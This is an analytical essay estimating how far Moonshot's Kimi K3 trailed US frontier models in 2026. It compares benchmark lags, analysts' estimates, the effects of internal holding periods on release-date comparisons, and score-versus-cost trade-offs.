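Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its lag behind US models that day ranged from zero to more than seven months, depending on the test. K3 ranked above every US model at building web pages. It was five weeks behind on the Intelligence Index, more than four months behind on the ECI and more than seven months behind on FrontierMath (all calculated). Analysts relied on different results, and their estimates ranged from weeks to about six months.

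With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. When it was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 37 days old, and Fable 5's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was 49 days old. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

### The results and the months

Each lag in the table is calculated from the release of the first US model known to have matched or beaten K3. "At least" marks the rows where an older US model may have done so too.

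| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US results | First US model at K3's level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 | Fable 5 1,631, Sol 1,618 | None | None (K3 led) |
| Moonshot's 35 launch tests | Beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19, Fable 5 on 12 | – | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | about 57 | Fable 5 60, Sol about 59 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 |
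| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 32% | 76% on average | GPT-5.5 | at least 2.8 |
| ECI, September 2026 edition | 157.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 4.4 |
| FrontierMath | about 39% on Tier 4 | close to 90% on Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | at least 7.1 |

The Arena ratings and Tier 4 scores come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the win counts come from scaling01. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the release date listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Counting to that date instead would add 11 days, or about 0.4 months, to every lag.

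Arena's front-end ranking comes from people's votes on web pages that the models build. K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters should prefer its page in about 57 per cent of comparisons between the two (calculated). K3 was the first Chinese model to top this ranking. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* pointed out that K3 placed considerably lower in general text than in front-end coding.

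The cybersecurity row is the least complete. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI planned to test K3 once its weights were public, the same way it had tested the two models behind its estimate of four to seven months. The Decoder wrote that K3's first cyber results fit that estimate. They are compatible with it, but the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI supports only the minimum in the table.

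### Moonshot's own tests

Moonshot chose the 35 tests it published at launch. By scaling01's count, 12 tested vision, 12 were agentic, eight tested coding and three covered knowledge and reasoning. The set included no cybersecurity test and no serious mathematics test. In the table above, K3's longest lag is in mathematics, and its ExploitBench score is less than half the US average.

Counting wins also puts K3 ahead of Sol, which it beat on 19 of the 35 tests, even though Moonshot itself ranked Sol higher. This method gives a lead of a tenth of a point the same weight as a lead of ten points.

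Moonshot AI later published a longer table of 45 tests in its model card, *Kimi K3*. K3 beat GPT-5.5, then almost three months old, on 42 of the 44 tests with scores for both models. It tied on one and lost only on CritPt, a set of physics research problems, where it scored 23.4 to GPT-5.5's 27.1. These counts are calculated from the table, using scores without tools where it gives two. On this evidence, K3 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at most of the work Moonshot tested, but was again weakest at hard science.

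Some tests can't separate the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5, K3 and Sol all scored between 88.0 and 88.8. On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer, K3 scored 84.8 and Fable 5 85.0. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, where all the scores are lower, K3 scored 58.3 and Fable 5 66.1. A developer that reported only OSWorld-Verified would show the two models nearly tied.

A few of K3's wins over Fable 5 are doubtful. Anthropic's service passes some requests to a weaker model, and Moonshot AI records each of these as a fallback. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, but 35 per cent of Fable 5's tasks involved a fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, K3 won by 28.3 to 25.7, with fallbacks on 40 per cent of Fable 5's tasks. A customer would meet the same fallbacks, so these wins are fully valid for a buyer, but they are weaker evidence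 of what Fable 5 itself can do.

### How firm is the ECI lag?

Epoch AI had no ECI score for K3 on launch day, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. The first used the Intelligence Index, because models that do well on one scale usually do well on the other. Index scores can't go above 100 but ECI scores have no upper limit, so a straight line fits the two badly. scaling01 therefore converted each index score p, written as a fraction, to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which also have no upper limit. This cut the average error by 37 per cent and gave K3 an estimated ECI of 158.3, with an 80 per cent interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

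Epoch AI's first test results for K3 came out while scaling01 was still writing. Applying the ECI method to those results and some of Moonshot's gave an estimate of 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's own score in September was 157.3, between the two estimates.

Even the higher estimate would have left K3 just below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag would still have been 4.4 months. The lag is therefore one month on the index and four on the ECI because the two scales rank US models differently, not because K3 did unusually badly on Epoch AI's tests. K3 was about two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the index, but on the ECI it was behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which is seven weeks older than GPT-5.5.

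The uncertainty in K3's score matters more. Its interval in September ran from 154.7 to 159.7. With US scores fixed, the bottom of that range would put K3 level with GPT-5.2 Pro, a lag of 7.1 months, and the top would put it between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of 2.8 months (both lags calculated).

### K3 in daily use

A few people compared K3 with US models in their own work, and their impressions can also be turned into months.

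Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, used K3 to help build a software framework. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Lambert, he rated K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 for such tasks, which makes the lag 2.8 to 4.4 months (calculated). He found K3's code simpler and easier to read, but when he had OpenAI's Codex check it, Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed.

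Dean Ball of OpenAI thought K3 was about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. That is a lag of 3.5 to 6.5 months (calculated). Ball works for a competitor, but he called K3 a very good model and didn't think copying from US models could explain its performance.

Cybersecurity testers disagreed about K3. One used a private test and placed it a tier below Sol, close to GPT-5.5. Another was disappointed and found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests.

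These impressions come from the first days, when Moonshot's servers were so overloaded that some users couldn't get a reply. Still, those that imply a lag in months agree better with the ECI than with the Intelligence Index.

### Weeks

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the shortest estimate. According to Flanders-China, his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" said that the old figure of six to eight months no longer held and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Flanders-China's account cites K3's place on the Intelligence Index and its first place in Arena's front-end ranking, but gives no calculation. A five-week gap on the index would fit his description.

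The claim changed a little as it spread. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that K3 had narrowed the gap to weeks, but the analysts cited in the article's subheading only forecast that K3 could narrow it "within 'weeks'". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba, which owns Chow's newspaper, had announced its model, Qwen3.8, but not yet released it. When the model came out in August, Epoch AI scored it slightly below K3.

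Axios made the strongest claim, in a headline saying that China had erased the US lead. The article itself used the two Arena rankings to support a narrower claim, that K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago". On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 performs in real work.

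The "six to eight months" and "weeks" estimates also use different measures. CAISI's eight months, which Axios cited as the earlier estimate, was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Epoch AI scored below Kimi K2.6. On both the ECI and the Intelligence Index, the lag at launch fell by less than a month (calculated) between Kimi K2.6 in April and K3 in July. It went from 5.1 months to 4.4 on the ECI and from 2.0 to 1.2 on the Intelligence Index.

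According to Fortune (2026), K3 was also a surprise because analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. That would have been at least seven months after Anthropic released Fable 5. If K3 was as powerful as Fable 5, it came about half a year earlier than analysts expected. But it scored three points lower on the Intelligence Index, and Moonshot didn't claim to have matched Fable 5.

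### Three to five months

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from a "debated 6-9 months" to "say 3-5 months". He meant either the gap between open and closed models or the one between China and the United States. He cited K3's rankings of second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, third on the Intelligence Index and first in front-end coding.

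K3 had no lag in front-end coding and was 1.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, and its second place on the Vals AI index can't be converted into months on its own. His estimate of three to five months is closer to the ECI lag and to Brand's experience with coding than to these rankings, so it seems to be an overall judgement. In the podcast he put the lag in agentic coding at "a couple months".

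Lambert also called K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1, and the ECI supports this. R1 was 4.3 months behind the US model it matched when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Counted the same way, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

### Four to six months

Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. He also relied on an unofficial ECI score that placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which he took to mean it was six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

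K3 came out 5.3 months after Opus 4.6 and 3.0 months after Opus 4.7 (calculated), so neither release date gives his six months. That figure more likely comes from the trend lines, since he adds that K3 was exactly on the Chinese one.

He combined this with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Greenblatt tested how well K3 does mathematics without writing out any steps and placed it about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The midpoint of their release dates is 10.7 months before K3's release (calculated). Greenblatt credited K3 with some other advantages and settled on a lag of about eight months. Mowshowitz concluded that K3 was further behind in pretraining than in the later stages, where developers train a model to reason and carry out tasks.

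scaling01 also relied on the ECI but reported two figures. The first came from the neighbouring US models. With a score of 155.5, K3 was just above GPT-5.3-Codex and below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, and probably near the upper end.

The second figure, 6.1 months, is the horizontal distance between a trend line through the US records and another through the Chinese ones. scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't depend on which model is next in the ranking. But a straight line is slow to reflect a real change, so if K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, the trend would not show it at first. On the Intelligence Index, the gap was 2.9 months by trend line and 1.2 to 1.6 months by comparison with neighbouring models, so K3 did better than earlier Chinese releases had suggested. scaling01 left open whether K3 was an outlier, pending later releases.

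Both estimates used preliminary scores, and the later official score gives a shorter lag. Epoch AI's trend line for US models reaches K3's official score of 157.3 around mid-February 2026, five months before K3's release (calculated). That lag is a month shorter than Mowshowitz's median and scaling01's trend figure, and is at the top of Lambert's range.

### Do the benchmarks overstate K3?

Epoch AI's later result largely settled the dispute over K3's ECI score. A second dispute, over whether K3 is as good in use as its scores suggest, is harder to settle.

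Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found K3 brittle in a way that suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Mowshowitz expected the benchmarks to overstate K3's abilities only modestly and treated them as proof that it was a strong model. Lambert called it a true frontier model and warned that many people who shape opinion on AI have a commercial reason to talk open models down. That warning applies to Clark, since Anthropic competes with Moonshot, while Lambert publicly supports open-weight models.

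Moonshot AI acknowledged in its announcement that K3 has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. It also warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions when an instruction is ambiguous, and that its quality can become unstable if a user switches to it mid-session. Most benchmarks wouldn't detect problems like these, because they set a clear task and start a new session each time.

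### What should count

The rest of the disagreement is about which abilities matter, and more testing of K3 would not resolve it. Brand complained that after every open release, each side cites its favourite benchmarks, one to show the model is at the frontier and the other to show it is a year behind. He admitted doing this himself.

scaling01 rejects the Intelligence Index as a measure of general ability because agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of its weight. On this view the index measures everyday usefulness. Lambert would accept that description and draw the opposite conclusion. If software engineering is what customers pay for, then being a couple of months behind at it is the result that matters, even if US models keep a longer lead on rare and difficult problems. Mowshowitz cares most about long tasks, because automating AI research and carrying out cyberattacks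 both depend on them. By that standard, K3's distance from the best US models on the cyber range counts for more than its web pages.

Lambert and Brand also disagreed about when an open model should count as available. Lambert thought K3's size could delay its use at scale by an extra month, because outside companies first have to learn to run it, while closed developers do this work before they announce a model. Brand expected a shorter delay because Chinese developers now give hosting companies the weights in advance.

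*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judged K3 by the work it could do. According to the paper, nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 could handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue. K3 trailed US models by at least as many months as R1 had, so by this standard Chinese models had become far more useful although the lag had not shortened.

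## What public release dates leave out

Release dates don't show how long a developer had a model before releasing it. By release dates, Kimi K3 was 1.2 months behind US models on the Intelligence Index, because the first US model to score as high was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. But Anthropic's staff had been using a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, since February. If Mythos Preview would have matched K3 on the index, counting from February makes the lag 4.7 months. On the ECI, the same change adds nine days to the lag (both figures are calculated). Scores also don't show how much computing a model needed to reach them.

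### Two dates for one model

Some models have two plausible dates that are weeks or months apart. Those for o3, Grok 3 and Qwen3-Max come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Days between (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 Dec 2024, announcement | 16 Apr 2025, release | 117 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025, publication | 9 Apr 2025, release | 51 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 5 Sep 2025, publication | 24 Sep 2025, release | 19 |
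| Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 24 Feb 2026, internal use | 9 Jun 2026, general release | 105 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026, preview | 13 Aug 2026, full version | 111 |

Counting from o3's announcement instead of its release adds almost four months to the lag of two Chinese models. On METR's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking reached o3's level 6.7 months after OpenAI released o3 and 10.5 months after OpenAI announced it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is level with o3 on Epoch AI's revised scores, came out 7.5 months after o3's release and 11.4 months after its announcement. All of these lags are calculated.

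I don't think the longer figures hold up, because OpenAI didn't release the model it announced in December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the April model was a different one that used less computing power for each answer. The December preview scored 76 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its lower compute setting and 88 per cent at its higher one. The released o3 scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium. METR's and Epoch AI's o3 scores are for the April model, so they should be dated to April. The preview does show that OpenAI could do better on these puzzles in December than with the product it sold four months later, although it had trained the preview on puzzles from the test's public training set.

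The same problem applies to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Epoch AI's September scores, the April preview scores 149.2, level with GPT-5, and the August version scores 155.2, level with GPT-5.2 Pro. The table shows the lag for each combination of score and date, treating scores within one point as equal.

| Score | Lag with the April date (months, calculated) | Lag with the August date (months, calculated) |
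|---|---|---|
| April preview, 149.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| August version, 155.2 | 4.4 | 8.0 |

Only the 8.5- and 8.0-month estimates pair a score with the date of the version that earned it. Combining the newest score for "DeepSeek V4 Pro" with the date the name first appeared would give a lag of 4.4 months, about half the real figure.

### Mythos Preview and the lag of Kimi K3

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives an unusually full timeline. Anthropic let its staff use an early version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. On 7 April it announced that, because of the model's large increase in capabilities, it would not release it generally but would offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 followed in June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations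 of one new model, so Fable 5 is not just a renamed Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are close in ability, though, as scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview and gives Fable 5 160.

The table shows how K3's lag changes if Mythos Preview counts as a US model. The Intelligence Index column is based on the assumption that Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as K3.

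| US models counted | Intelligence Index (months, calculated) | ECI (months, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| General releases only | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Mythos Preview as well, from 7 April | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Mythos Preview as well, from 24 February | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The ECI lag hardly changes because OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and that model also scores above K3. When one US company holds a model back, the lag changes only if no other US company has already released one as good.

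The February row is also the least reliable. Most of Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview come from the final version, and nobody outside the company knows how well the 24 February version would have done. The row is also inconsistent, because it dates Anthropic's model from internal use and OpenAI's from release, though OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.4 Pro before 5 March too. scaling01 chose 7 April for similar reasons.

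### Is the real frontier inside the laboratories?

Because of cases like Mythos Preview, some analysts argue that public release dates make China look closer to the US than it is. US developers hold finished models back for testing, safety or commercial reasons, while Chinese developers release theirs immediately. A Chinese model released three months after its American equivalent might therefore be five or six months behind in development.

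According to a summary of commentator Nate B Jones's *Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*, US laboratories' internal models are four to six months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese models are six to seven months behind those internal models. Subtracting the first range from the second gives a public lag of zero to three months (calculated), which fits K3's lag on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI. The summary gives no evidence for the internal lead.

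Holding times enter the lag in a simple way:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + US holding time − Chinese holding time.

If US and Chinese developers both hold their models for two months before release, release dates give the correct lag. They understate it only if the US developer held its model longer than the Chinese developer did. The relevant US model is the one the Chinese model matched, which is usually several months old, so a stronger unreleased US model widens the score gap but doesn't change that lag.

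US developers rarely say when they trained a model, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave an approximate date in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, or roughly between January and April 2024. Anthropic released the first version on 20 June 2024, which implies a delay of about two to five months between training and release. If Amodei meant the updated version of October 2024, the delay was six to nine months.

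The argument can explain why China seems to be catching up only if US developers are holding models for longer than before. These cases don't show that. The 105 days from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 fall inside the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. The comparison is rough, but a longer series would be hard to build. METR complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that laboratories develop models in secret and announce them only on release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected figures for how long outside evaluators had access before launch, but warned that many developers don't disclose this. These periods also start only when the developer grants access, so they give a minimum for the holding time.

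Anthropic's later releases also kept less from the public. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 were the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific computing, the restricted version scored 75.3 per cent and the public one 74.6. Fable 5.2's safeguards intervene mainly in cybersecurity and biology, so a general index that tests it misses little of the restricted model's capability, though an estimate of the lag in cybersecurity could miss much more.

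### Do Chinese developers release at once?

Amodei dated DeepSeek-V3's training to November and December 2024, and Epoch AI dates its release to 26 December, so DeepSeek held the model for less than two months before releasing it.

V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also the only pair with published training dates for both models. Amodei concluded that V3 came close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. V3 was released 6.2 months after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using training dates adds about one to four months to the lag (both figures are calculated). Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but the training dates are specific and he acknowledged that V3 was a real innovation.

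In early April 2026, AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* listed six models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet published them, including GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and MiniMax M2.7. AI Productivity is a minor site, and "withholding" can mislead. Alibaba was already offering Qwen 3.6 Plus through its own service, and Epoch AI dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April. A delay in publishing weights lengthens the lag of open-weight models, but not of Chinese models as a whole if people can already use them online.

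Chinese developers don't always release everything they have. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 over cybersecurity risks, and Moonshot built a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it released. Neither case shows when training ended. If Chinese developers now also spend a month or two on testing, estimates of the gap must subtract that time from the US release delay.

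I think public release dates probably understate the lag. Anthropic clearly had Mythos-level ability well before the public did, and scaling01 thinks that more thorough US safety testing could add about a month. But the evidence doesn't justify adding four to six months to every published figure. The best-documented pair gives one to four months, and it dates from 2024.

Developers' own estimates of the lag are also inconclusive. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek-R1 temporarily cut the US lead from 18 months to six. On the ECI, R1 trailed by 4.3 months. A developer can compare a rival's model with its own unreleased ones, which may make its estimate better informed but prevents outsiders from checking it.

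### What buyers and rivals can get

Release lags are usually defended as a measure of what people can obtain. A company choosing a model in May 2026 couldn't subscribe to Mythos Preview, so for that buyer the release date is the right one to use. Axios pointed out that a model like Kimi K3, which is near the frontier, costs 40 per cent less and can run on a company's own machines, may be the more attractive choice even if it isn't the best in the world.

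Release dates also have a practical advantage, because independent testers can run a released model and dispute the developer's results. For an unreleased model, the public has only the developer's claims and the findings of the few evaluators the developer allows to test it.

Public release dates don't suit every question, because a developer can use a model before selling it. METR warned that models could cause harm during internal use, and a company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Dates of first internal use are better for determining which country first had a dangerous or strategically useful ability, even though they are less reliable.

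Some models are available to selected organisations but not to the public. From April, selected organisations that maintain important software could use Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in that software, while their competitors could not. The US frontier therefore advanced for those organisations two months before it did for everyone else. Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and later restored it for a set of US organisations, after the US government approved.

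### Equal scores at different costs

Trackers also have to choose an effort setting for each reasoning model that has one, as most do. At a higher setting, the model writes more tokens before it answers, which uses more computing and costs more. In April 2025 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which had both been released on the same day. The table gives their scores on ARC-AGI-1. The costs are for tasks in the harder ARC-AGI-2, so they show relative expense, not the price of these scores.

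| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low | 21% | $0.05 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 42% | $0.23 |
| o3 | Low | 41% | $1.22 |
| o3 | Medium | 53% | $2.52 |

A tracker based only on scores would rate o4-mini at medium effort and o3 at low effort as equal, even though o3 cost 5.3 times as much per task. Running the 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 once would cost about $28 with o4-mini and $146 with o3 (both calculated). Price is only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses, though it is a better one when the same company released both models on the same day.

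Models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. The Decoder reported that o1-pro, an older OpenAI model, cost about $11 a task, while o4-mini at low effort got roughly the same result for five cents, a ratio of 220 to one (calculated). Comparing only their scores would not show this improvement.

A model's position can also change with the amount of computing it uses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the o3 preview scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit for the test, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. For the higher score it made 1,024 attempts at each task, at an estimated cost of up to $30,000 a task, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. A later Chinese model that scored 80 per cent would have caught up with the preview at the lower computing setting but not at the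 higher one.

The highest setting may not produce a usable score. At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks before it failed or ran out of time, and got 82 per cent of those right. Counting the other 63 as wrong would lower its score to about 30 per cent (calculated), well below its result at medium effort. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard, partly because the tasks o3 finished first tended to be easier.

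### Tokens or dollars?

Like Moonshot's tests, Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 uses maximum effort, with each model at its highest available setting unless it notes otherwise. Because of the exceptions, some rows compare models at different effort levels. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, for example, Fable 5.2 was scored at extra-high effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium.

scaling01 argues that K3 reasons less efficiently than US models, and that the lag would be longer if trackers took this into account. That is reasonable if computing is scarce, because a country with a fixed number of chips can run fewer copies of a model that needs more computing per answer. A customer who pays by the task might reach the opposite conclusion. Kimi K2.5 cost about an eighth as much per ARC-AGI-2 task as Claude Opus 4.5, although it also solved far fewer of them.

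One way to include cost would be to measure the lag only among models that stay within a spending limit. With a limit of 25 cents a task, the best OpenAI score in the table is o4-mini's 42 per cent, not o3's 53. A later Chinese model that scored 45 per cent at 25 cents a task would still trail o3 but would beat both OpenAI models at that price. Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis sets such a limit when ranking models, so the lags they report show when Chinese models reached a US score, regardless of what each side spent to reach it.
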